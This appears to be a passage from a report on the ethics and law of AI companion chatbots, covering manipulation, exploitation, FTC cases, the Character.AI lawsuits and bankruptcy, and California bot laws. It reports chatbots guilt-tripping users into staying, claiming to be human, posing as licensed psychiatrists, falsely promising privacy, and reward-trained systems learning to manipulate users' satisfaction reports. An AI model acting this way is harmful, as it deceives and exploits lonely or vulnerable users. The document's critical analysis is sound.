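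Elena would struggle to meet that standard, because the company could make her indifferent by editing one line of her persona prompt. That makes her behaviour weaker evidence of love than a person's would be. Danaher accepts that a robot, like a human, can be a true friend to several people at once. But "I exist solely for you", a line from the audit of chatbot goodbyes, conflicts with how the service behaves towards its other users. Whether language models have any feelings of their own is an open question. Even if they do, Elena's words would be poor evidence that she loves Martin, because the company could have had her say them to anyone.

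Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, reject simulated affection from robot companions for frail older people. They argue that most of us want to be loved, not merely to believe that we are. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it. In their view, comfort that depends on a false belief about a robot doesn't give people what they want, and someone who deliberately provides it treats them as objects to manage, even if they become happier.

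Robert Sparrow made an earlier version of this argument about robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He adds that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, which they violate when they sentimentally treat a machine as a friend.

Martin doesn't believe that Elena is a woman who loves him. In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow predict that users like him, who have no illusions, will get only a slight and passing pleasure from a robot, like that of an interesting view from a window. Later experiments suggest they were half right, because the relief from loneliness was real but had mostly gone by the next day.

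But their objection doesn't require a conscious mistake, because they also count unconscious reactions as delusions. Martin may know that Elena is a chatbot and still feel, when his phone buzzes, that someone has been thinking of him.

### Love as make-believe

People can cry over characters in novels without being deluded, and some philosophers, including Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts, explain relationships with chatbots in the same way. Voinea, Register and colleagues set out this view using Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which compares a novel to a prop in a children's game, such as a cup used as a stethoscope when playing doctor. A novel's text guides what readers imagine, and a chatbot's messages similarly guide the user in imagining a partner. The user really feels the emotions but doesn't need to believe the story, just as someone can be frightened by a film about snakes without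 thinking there are snakes in the cinema.

Mallory argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and have meaning only within the make-believe. If so, Elena's "I love you" isn't a lie, because it doesn't state anything outside the make-believe.

Some users describe their relationships in similar terms. Voinea and colleagues discuss Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customised ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she didn't believe Leo was real, but that his effects on her life were. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance books. Unlike a reader, Ayrin helped to write the story. She chose Leo's personality and told the chatbot her sexual fantasies, which it built on by giving Leo two other lovers.

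Make-believe can excuse what a character says, but not what a company says about the character in advertisements. Sparrow quotes promotional material that called Sony's robot dog AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Replika has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares". Customers read these product claims before they have joined any game of make-believe. Character.AI took a more honest approach by telling users, in a notice where they type their messages, that everything the characters say is made up.

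### When users say the love is real

Some users sincerely say that they are in love with a chatbot, and don't describe the relationship as a story. This can be compatible with the make-believe view, because love doesn't have to be returned, and a person can have strong feelings for someone who doesn't exist. Ayrin could truthfully say that she loves Leo without having any false belief about ChatGPT.

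A better test is how users react when a companion changes or disappears. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* summarises a 2026 paper in which Roberts defends the make-believe view. Roberts notes that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and thinks this is because they know little is at stake morally. That may be true of most users, but it doesn't fit the Replika users who felt they had lost a partner in 2023, or the RedNote users who tried to move a companion to another service and doubted it was still the same one.

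Grief is compatible with the make-believe view, because people also grieve when a favourite series ends. But they don't usually worry about how the characters will feel without them. If Martin turns down a weekend away because he would miss his evenings with Elena, he may still be enjoying a fiction. If he turns it down because she would be lonely, his decision makes sense only if she has feelings. He might do this and still answer correctly when asked whether she is software. So a user can know the truth when he pays and later make decisions as if the chatbot had feelings.

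Voinea and colleagues call companion apps "leaky" fiction because their design weakens the barrier between the story and real life. The messages appear in a chat window like the one people use to write to friends, they refer to events in the user's own life, and the story has no set ending. Voinea and colleagues suspect that companies chose this design for commercial reasons.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) judge robot deception by its harmful effects, such as misplaced trust among vulnerable people. By that standard, Elena's declaration of love does Martin little harm if he treats it as part of a story. It could do much more harm to a man who follows her advice about his medication because he thinks she cares about him. Roberts also warns that people may believe false things because a likeable character said them, even if they know the character is fictional.

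Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, conclude that the view that users are engaging in make-believe helps to explain their relationships with chatbots but doesn't resolve the ethical worries about them. That seems right, because users' knowledge that the love is simulated wouldn't excuse a company that made it hard for them to leave.

### What counts as manipulation

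According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential definition of manipulation comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who treats it as a kind of trickery. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken or inappropriate.

Manipulation doesn't require a false statement, so a company can manipulate Martin even if it has told him everything about how Elena works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives everyday examples that include guilt trips and emotional blackmail, in which someone threatens to sulk or withdraw their friendship unless they get their way. An AI boyfriend who blocks a woman during an argument until she wins him back does much the same thing.

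A company that thinks its chatbot has no feelings must also think that users have no reason to feel guilty about leaving it. If the company keeps a guilt trip such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" because it makes people stay, it is trying to make users feel guilt that is unwarranted by its own standards, which is manipulation under Noggle's definition. To avoid this conclusion, the company would have to claim that the chatbot really suffers when people leave.

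A companion app that guilt-trips a user uses an emotion from the story to change a real decision about how he spends his evening or his money. A novelist also makes readers feel sorry for people who never existed, but that pity is a fitting response to the story and normally stays within it.

Curiosity is harder to judge. If Elena hints at a secret and then tells Martin a good story about it, she has done what a thriller writer does. But if the model hints only to keep him writing, and follows with another hint instead of an answer, the company is relying on an expectation it knows the chatbot won't satisfy.

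Noggle's definition also requires an attempt, so a company isn't manipulating users if its reward model gives higher scores to guilt-inducing replies and nobody there has noticed. It starts to manipulate them when it learns what the replies do and keeps them for that reason. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, which might cover the unnoticed case too.

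### Whose side is the companion on?

Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals serve in every kind of robot deception. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for a more handsome man, and the woman who receives them falls in love with a person who doesn't really exist.

Martin knows that software writes Elena's messages. He may not know that the service chose her hint about a secret in order to keep him writing. This is close to Danaher's hidden state deception, because Elena seems interested in Martin while a part of the system he can't see works towards a different goal.

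Danaher thinks such deception can amount to betrayal, drawing on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. Thin relations, such as ordinary purchases, have a limited purpose and few duties beyond the contract. Thick relations, such as friendship and family, depend on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and involve duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a company that markets a robot as a friend can't avoid those duties by pointing out that it is only a robot. The loyalty is owed to the user, because the manufacturer is an outsider to the relationship.

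Danaher also thinks that people who regard all affection from robots as fake will find it hard to explain what is wrong with this betrayal. But they can explain it more simply by saying that the company offered a partner, which implies someone on the user's side, and then tuned the product to serve itself. Danaher himself mentions that lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty without being their friends. A company that runs a companion app could have a similar duty to its users even if the chatbot feels nothing.

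### What counts as exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, even if they know all the facts, agree to the deal and end up better off. For example, suppose a locksmith who normally charges $80 asks $900 from a woman locked out of her house in the snow. She is right to pay, because the alternative is worse, but the locksmith has still exploited her.

The charge therefore holds only if the company behind a companion app profits from a user's loneliness and does so on unfair terms. Companies often do profit from loneliness. That proves little, since dentists profit from toothache without wronging their patients, so the argument depends on whether the terms are fair.

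A price of $15 a month doesn't look unfair when hundreds of other apps are available. But Martin's position changes as he becomes attached. After two years, the service holds the notes that make up his history with Elena, and no competitor sells Elena. If the company raises the price to $60, he has to pay or lose her. He is now in much the same position as the woman in the snow, except that the company helped to put him there. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) see a risk of exploitation in companion AIs for a similar reason: their makers design long-term interaction to create emotional bonds.

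Charging by the message can also be unfair. At 10 cents a message, a widower pays $2 if he sends 20 on an ordinary evening and $20 if he sends 200 on the anniversary of his wife's death. The company earns most from him when he is least able to consider whether the conversation is worth the money. A flat subscription avoids this problem, but the company can still raise the price later.

A companion chatbot would be most clearly unfair to its user if it made him lonelier, for example by acting hurt whenever he saw his friends. The company would then be selling him relief from loneliness that its chatbot was making worse.

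### Paid company, romance novels and gambling

A hired companion may laugh at a joke she has heard many times, but a customer who knows she is working has little reason to feel deceived. If her performance is acceptable, it is hard to see why the chatbot Elena's isn't. This comparison is a good answer to the charge that Elena misrepresents feelings.

The comparison with a hired companion is less helpful against the other charges. A hired companion might come to like her customer, notice that he is ill or refuse to see him again. She also has to go home, which limits how much he can spend on her. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that relationships with people and animals are rewarding partly because the other party has their own needs and so makes unpredictable, sometimes inconvenient demands on us. They noticed that makers of robot pets wanted robots that sulked when neglected but that their owners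 could always switch off. Companion apps now do something similar.

One advantage of chatbots is that they can spare people the work of hired companionship, which may involve putting up with customers they dislike or fear.

Romance novels also let people enjoy an invented lover in private, and publishers want readers to buy the next one, but every reader gets the same text. A publisher can't tell when a reader is about to put the book down, or rewrite the page to keep her reading. Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel that was followed by reports of suicides among young men. Goethe couldn't see which readers were in danger or change their copies, whereas a chatbot company can monitor conversations and change its product. Voinea and colleagues therefore hold the company responsible for harms that it could reasonably have foreseen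 and prevented.

Gambling is a closer comparison where money is concerned. Both businesses can sell credits, and some customers struggle to stop. Many countries let adults gamble but also let them ban themselves from casinos, which suggests one way to respect a user's choices without leaving him to struggle alone. However, a casino profits from its customers' losses, while a conversation can leave both the user and the company better off. A casino can also tell customers the exact odds of losing at roulette, but nobody can tell Martin how likely he is to become too attached to Elena to leave.

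### A companion tuned to the user's goals

Suppose a company asks Martin what he wants before he meets Elena, and he says he wants companionship after work, practice at talking to women, and to be in bed by eleven. The company then trains its reward model to favour replies that help with these goals over replies that keep him writing. At eight in the evening, the reward model might still score the hint about a secret above "Sleep well", but at ten to eleven it would score "Sleep well" higher.

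This would answer most of the manipulation charge, because the system would no longer have a hidden goal that conflicted with Martin's. But Elena could still manipulate him for his own good, perhaps by saying that she would cry if he stayed up late. Under Noggle's definition, this is still trickery if the company thinks there is nobody to cry. The case is different if Martin asked for this, as people sometimes ask a friend to nag them about smoking.

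Training on users' goals can also go wrong. If the company measured success by asking Martin whether he was satisfied, the system might learn to manipulate him into saying yes, as Williams and Carroll's models did with some simulated users. It would be safer to use measures that don't depend on what he reports, such as when he closed the app and how much he spent.

His goals may also change. After three months he might say he wants to talk to Elena all night. This could be a considered choice or a result of the attachment the app encouraged. The company could ask him again outside the chat, in plain words and not in Elena's voice, and wait a few days before changing anything.

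None of this would affect the accusation about feelings, because Elena would still say that she loved him. It wouldn't settle the accusation of exploitation either, since a helpful companion can still be unfairly expensive. The more Elena helped Martin, the more the company could charge him to keep her.

### Developers who refuse and developers who sell

Some AI companies don't want their products to act as romantic partners. In an October 2026 interview for a health conference, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, called AI romantic partners "a terrible use of AI" and said people should not do it (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*). She said that Claude "can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner", because these are fundamental human relationships. She also compared AI partners to social media, which in her view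 has already replaced much face-to-face contact.

Her objection differs from the three charges because AI partners could draw people away from one another even if every company were honest and fair. The evidence for this is limited, since the trials have mostly tested short or practical use of chatbots. A company's disapproval has limited effect on how people use its product. Vera, the woman in Massachusetts, exchanged declarations of love with Claude, for example.

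Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken a more permissive position, writing that if users want the chatbot to "act like a friend, ChatGPT should do it", according to Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025). OpenAI had made ChatGPT less effusive after the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to it, and Altman was responding to users who complained that it now sounded like a robot. He was writing about friendship, but letting users decide would also allow romance unless there is some other reason to treat the two differently. Replika makes no such distinction and sells the romantic partner as a feature.

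### The case for the users

Defenders of AI partners can argue that adults don't have to prove that watching soap operas or building model railways is good for them before spending $15 a month on it. Martin's evenings with Elena harm no one else, and he knows she is a chatbot.

For some people, such as a housebound man or a widow whose friends have died, the alternative to a chatbot may be having nobody to talk to. The relief it gives can be worth having even if it fades by morning, as with a painkiller. These people may already have spent years trying to find the real company that critics recommend.

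A chatbot can also let users practise refusing a request or admitting an attraction without risking ridicule or violence. Voinea and colleagues mention Rosanna Ramos, who turned to chatbots while she was in an abusive relationship. She knew her chatbot partner was an AI and sometimes pretended he was real. There is little evidence yet that such practice carries over to relationships with people, and a chatbot that accepts everything may prepare users poorly for them. But this is a reason to build chatbots that are better for practice, perhaps by having them sometimes refuse what the user wants.

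Defenders also object to how critics describe users. Anyone who calls Ayrin deluded ignores what she says about her own beliefs. Mallory's view avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that machines have abilities they lack or that users are deluded when they aren't.

Even Sparrow and Sparrow give the defenders some support. They complain that society neglects older people's opinions, and they propose judging care robots by whether the people concerned would choose them when fully informed. To find out, they suggest a deliberative poll, in which a representative group questions experts on both sides before voting. A companion app seems to pass this test when its user understands it and still wants it. But Sparrow and Sparrow insist that the poll must offer real alternatives, such as human care that costs more or comes in shorter visits. They argue that asking people to choose between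 a robot and no carer at all would misrepresent the options.

Many users of companion apps have never had such alternatives. Sparrow worries that robot companions give society an excuse not to deal with the causes of isolation. He may be right, but the remedy would be more human company, and taking Elena away from Martin wouldn't provide any.

The argument from adult choice is a much weaker defence of what companies do after the sale. Martin's decision to stop talking at eleven deserves respect, just as his decision to subscribe does. Anyone who defends his right to subscribe has the same reason to object when a company uses guilt to keep him talking.

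## How consumer-protection and liability law applies

Paul paid to write to Elena because he believed she was a woman, so on Dougherty's account he never validly consented. An American regulator could reach a similar conclusion without discussing consent, by looking at what the seller led customers to believe and whether that belief affected what they bought.

### The test for a deceptive practice

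Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement that courts still use, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The seller says, does or leaves out something that is likely to mislead customers.
2. It is likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

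The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. A practice can be deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable customers, even if most would see through it. When a company aims its ads at a particular group, such as recently widowed men, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand them.

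An undisclosed bot meets all three conditions. Elena's profile and messages present her as a woman in Leeds, and Paul can reasonably believe this on an app that advertises real people. Whether she is real is material because he is paying for the chance to meet her.

Disclosing the bot only in the terms and conditions does little to protect a company from the FTC, which judges the overall impression customers get. A sentence in the small print doesn't correct a false impression created by the profile, photographs and messages. The agency took this approach to JDI's tiny "v" inside a "C". Private lawsuits can go differently, because a customer suing for fraud usually has to show that the company knew its statement was false and that the customer reasonably relied on it. The OnlyFans subscribers lost their fraud claim partly because the company had disclosed that third parties might be involved.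 Customers can't sue under the FTC Act and have to rely on state laws, many of which resemble it.

Martin read a clear notice that Elena was software, so the company did not deceive him about that. It could still deceive him about other things, such as the price, how much Elena remembers or who can read his messages. A character can also undermine the notice. Meta told Bue Wongbandue that Big sis Billie was AI, but the chatbot, shown with a blue tick, then told him it was real. A regulator would have to argue that the notice, the chatbot's claim and the tick together left a false impression. Meta could reply that a reasonable user who had seen the notice would take the claim as role-play. That is a harder case than Paul's, although Bue's repeated questions make the role-play defence weak in his case.

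Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals. At least one allegedly called itself a psychiatrist and gave a Pennsylvania licence number, according to Clark Hill's *Right to Know* (2026). The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, so its case doesn't depend only on the test for deception. Character.AI told users that everything its characters said was made up, but a licence number gives a user a specific reason to think that this character is an exception.

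### Match and other people's fakes

JDI and Ashley Madison made their own fake profiles. In September 2019, the FTC sued Match Group, which owns Match.com, Tinder and OkCupid, alleging that it sold Match.com subscriptions by using fake admirers that scammers had created.

Anyone could create a free profile on Match's site, but only subscribers could reply to messages. When somebody liked or wrote to a free user, Match emailed that user an ad. One ad began "You caught his eye" and asked whether he could be "the one". The user had to subscribe to see who he was and what he had written.

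The FTC alleged that millions of these notices came from accounts Match had already flagged as probably fraudulent, and that the company withheld emails from the same accounts when the recipient was a paying subscriber. A new subscriber who paid before Match finished reviewing the account would probably find a scammer, while one who paid after Match had deleted it saw a message that the profile was "unavailable".

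Match's own analysis found that between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent message. Some of them would have subscribed anyway, so the fakes caused fewer sales than this, but the complaint doesn't include an estimate. According to the FTC, up to 25% to 30% of the people who registered each day were there to attempt scams. In the worst months from 2013 to 2016, accounts that Match itself classed as fraudulent sent over half of the instant messages and favourites that users received.

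Match denied the allegations and accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and picking out unrepresentative data. It said it caught 85% of improper accounts within four hours, usually before they became active, and 96% within a day. Fast removal would have protected many users from scammers, but it wouldn't have helped someone who subscribed to read a message and found that the sender's account had been removed.

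Match also had a reason not to block messages from every flagged account immediately, since some belonged to genuine members. But the FTC alleged, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, that Match eventually confirmed 90% of the flagged accounts as fraudulent. If the risk was high enough to delay these messages for subscribers, it is hard to see why Match should have advertised them to non-subscribers.

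No court decided whether this was deceptive. In March 2022 the judge dismissed both claims about the messages, holding that Section 230 protected Match because other people had written them. The judge also ruled out monetary relief on two other claims, because the Supreme Court's decision the year before in AMG Capital Management v. FTC had stopped the agency from using its usual route to court to get customers' money back. The FTC's best remaining chance of obtaining money was the cancellation claim, which it had brought under a separate law on online subscriptions.

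Match settled for $14 million in August 2025. The main claims ended as follows.

| What the FTC objected to | What happened |
|---|---|
| Advertising messages from flagged accounts | Dismissed in 2022 |
| Exposing users to the risk of fraud | Dismissed in 2022 |
| A "free six months" guarantee with obscure conditions | Match must state the terms clearly |
| Shutting out customers who disputed a charge | Match must not retaliate |
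| A confusing cancellation process | Match must offer a simple one |

The payment comes to about $28 for each of the 499,691 subscriptions. The terms that Inside Privacy lists include nothing about fake admirers, and people who paid because of one got no ruling that Match had wronged them.

A platform can therefore profit from fake accounts it did not create if it uses a suspicious message to sell a subscription before investigating the sender, then keeps the fee. But the law is unsettled. In the OnlyFans case, a different judge ruled that Section 230 does not cover a company's own promises. That reasoning might also apply to Match, which itself wrote the email suggesting that a stranger might be "the one".

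Section 230 would give much less protection to a dating app that runs its own language model. The studio that used Claude wrote the persona prompt, showed the profiles and operated the conversations, so it couldn't plausibly claim that another user wrote Elena's messages. An app that gets automated profiles from outside agencies could try Match's argument.

### Regulators and companion apps

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of advertising with misleading health claims and testimonials and of designing the companion to make users emotionally dependent. They also objected to upgrade offers that appeared during emotional or sexual conversations, including blurred romantic pictures that users had to pay to see. A complaint like this doesn't start a court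 case or oblige the FTC to act.

The advertising claims fit the test for deception well. A promise that an app will improve someone's mental health is material, and the FTC can ask for the evidence behind it. The trials of companion chatbots found brief relief from loneliness but no lasting improvement, which would make some promises hard to support.

Dependence is harder to bring under the same test, because a company can encourage it without making a false statement. The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, which requires a substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm does not normally count as substantial by itself, but a small loss can if it affects many people.

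This favours apps that charge a flat subscription over apps that charge by the message. At the invented price of 10 cents a message, the "one more thing" reply to a goodbye was worth about 34 cents. Across a million goodbyes, users would spend an extra $340,000, which a regulator could present as a substantial injury. On an app with a flat subscription, the same reply takes up users' time and may make them feel guilty, but they spend no extra money, so the FTC would find it much harder to act. The company would also argue that users can avoid the loss by closing the app.

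The FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they earn money from engagement, how they create and approve characters, how they test for harm and what they tell users. The inquiry is mainly about children and teenagers, and Replika's maker is not one of the seven companies.

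The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow, since the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. But it can use these orders to obtain internal documents that outside researchers can't see, such as a company's own tests of how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye.

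Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika under European data protection law, which did not require it to show that the chatbot had deceived or injured anyone. The law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a contract, and to explain clearly what it does with the data. In February 2023 the authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis, that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had no working age checks when the authority stepped in. The age checks Luka introduced later were still deficient.

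The authority's 2023 order, after which Replika removed erotic role-play, affected users more than any American case has, though the authority did not rule on whether an app may sell simulated love. Such an order can change people's relationships with their companion chatbots without the regulator intending it and without any warning to users.

### Is a companion a product?

A regulator usually acts for the public, while someone who has suffered an injury can sue for compensation. The most important such suit against a companion chatbot company concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with a character on Character.AI. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, alleging that the app had caused his death.

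Part of her case relied on product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. The defendants replied that the app was not a product in this sense. They also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all her claims.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on May 20, 2025, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a digest of court dockets and official statements. She held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress, and dropped Alphabet from the case.

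She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question of free-speech protection open until both sides had produced more evidence.

The distinction between the app and the ideas in it would matter in lawsuits by adults too. Suppose a woman sued the maker of BIMOBIMO, whose AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments until she used up her free messages. She could call the blocking feature and the message limit defects in the app. The boyfriend's cruel words look more like expression. A reward model falls between the two, since it is engineering, but its only function is to choose what the character says.

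If courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, a government will need strong reasons to restrict flirtation because of its content. Claims about deceptive selling would be less open to a free-speech challenge, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Paul's case against the dating app would probably survive such a decision. A companion app could more easily defend "Of course I am, silly" as a line in a story, at least if the user had chosen a story.

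The Garcia ruling is a limited precedent. At that early stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision. The parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia formally dropped the case on October 15. Three other families' suits against Character Technologies also ended in October. Moen reports that the plaintiff in one of these suits, in New York, described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court had approved in July.

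The terms of the Garcia settlement are not on the docket. All four dismissals were "with prejudice", so the families can't bring the same claims again. As of October 25, 2026, Moen found no court decision holding a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The companies may well have paid to avoid such a ruling, but defendants also settle cases they expect to win, particularly when a trial would put a bereaved parent in front of a jury.

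An adult who paid for a romantic chatbot would have a harder case to make than these families. The company would point out that he chose the product, knew it was software and accepted its terms. Those terms may require disputes to go to arbitration or a distant court, as OnlyFans's terms did for the two subscribers in Illinois. He would also have to prove that the chatbot caused his injury, and the randomised trials would be of little help.

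States don't face all of these obstacles, because they can seek court orders and penalties under their own consumer-protection laws without proving that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. Florida sued OpenAI under such a law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on October 14. No judge had ruled on any of those suits by late October, according to Moen.

### Who gets the conversations

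Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia dropped her case. The company had collected an unusual amount of intimate material. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. According to that filing, the company had 12 million monthly active users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform.

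American bankruptcy law limits the sale of user data. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on customers' personal information, the company must follow the policy or get a judge's approval. The judge can approve the sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has examined it, and must find that it wouldn't break other laws. The Trustee called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" because it seemed to let the company sell at least some chat histories, and asked for an ombudsman. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that in November the court appointed an independent monitor to review the proposed sale of user data.

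The chatbots had been much clearer about privacy than the policy was. When someone asked whether conversations were private, one answered that it would not share them "without your explicit permission". Another, posing as a therapist, told testers that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me", according to a filing by the states quoted in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

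A chatbot's promises about privacy fit the test for deception better than its declarations of love do. A reasonable user might treat "I love you" as part of a story, but an answer about who can read the chat describes the service and affects what people reveal. The company could reply that it warned users not to believe its characters, but that would be an odd defence when it had let them answer questions about its own privacy practices.

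Character Technologies first agreed to sell Disney a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property for $20 million, subject to higher bids. For the platform and its accounts, it chose an opening bid of $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware one day earlier. Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

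A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its users' chat histories. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the package also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Under the original terms of the sale, the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

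The states argued that their privacy laws prohibited the sale of users' personal information, and that a buyer could not take over the platform without the safeguards required by consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws. They had warned in October that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary, so a new owner could reverse them.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a much higher bid, worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The whole bid, which also buys the brand, the apps and the AI models, comes to about $1.70 per adult American account.

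The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This removes the states' strongest objection, but adults' chats will still move to the new owner with their accounts. The company insists that this is not "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs intends to keep running the service. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

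Adult users have conflicting interests in whether their chats are transferred. Someone attached to a character needs the chat history to move, because without it the character can't draw on their past conversations. Someone who once described an affair or a suicide attempt to a chatbot may not want a new owner to have any of their chats. The seller could serve both by asking each user before transferring anything. However, the agreement with Smirks and Pangs depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

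*An Update on Character.ai* reminded users in October that they can still delete their accounts or download their data. Deleting an account also means giving up the companion, and it may not remove everything the company learned from the conversations. Jones questions whether the company had the right to use the data behind its models, and asked the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built them. If the training data included users' chats, deleting the chats now would leave their influence in the models, which Smirks and Pangs is also buying.

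The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, anyone a chatbot harmed before the sale will generally have to claim against what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors, while the new owner keeps the characters and the customers. EPIC's *AI Weekly* reprints a remark by Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". Her view is too pessimistic when dozens of states object, as the exclusion of minors' accounts shows, but users of a smaller app could not count on so much attention.

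## Laws written for companion chatbots, and whether disclosure works

Until recently, American regulators had to judge romance chatbots by general rules about deceptive selling and dangerous products. New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, California followed in October, and both states added stricter laws in autumn 2026. Most of the new rules either require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine or bar chatbots from behaving in certain ways with children.

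### California's 2018 bot law

California law bans using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law took effect in July 2019, before bots could hold much of a conversation. A seller who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

If a dating app charges Paul to write to Elena, a chatbot posing as a woman, a prosecutor may have to prove more than her false identity. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, also requires the seller to have the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". The prosecutor could point to messages in which Elena says she would love to meet Paul, since there is nobody for him to meet. If she had made only small talk, the seller could argue that Paul was wrong about who wrote the messages but not about what they said.

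The law also defines a bot as an account where software performs "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts, according to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025). This definition poorly fits services that mix software with hired people. On the China-based studio's dating apps, gig workers tapped one of three replies that a model had written, so a court would have to decide whether the person or the software had posted the message.

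Paul couldn't sue under this law. Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* notes that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, though they might try the state's broader unfair competition law.

A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these obstacles. It would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked what they were, and never pose as human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). Gausen and colleagues recommend a similar rule, which would have prohibited Big sis Billie's claim "I'm REAL". The bill stalled in committee that August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

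### Two laws that require a notice

California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. The definition depends on what the software can do, not how the company markets it, so a fake dating profile run by a language model should qualify. The law excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

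California's companion chatbot law requires a company to give a clear and conspicuous notice that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. The law doesn't specify when the notice must appear or whether the company must repeat it. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law also doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies give the notice even if they think most users already know the chatbot isn't human.

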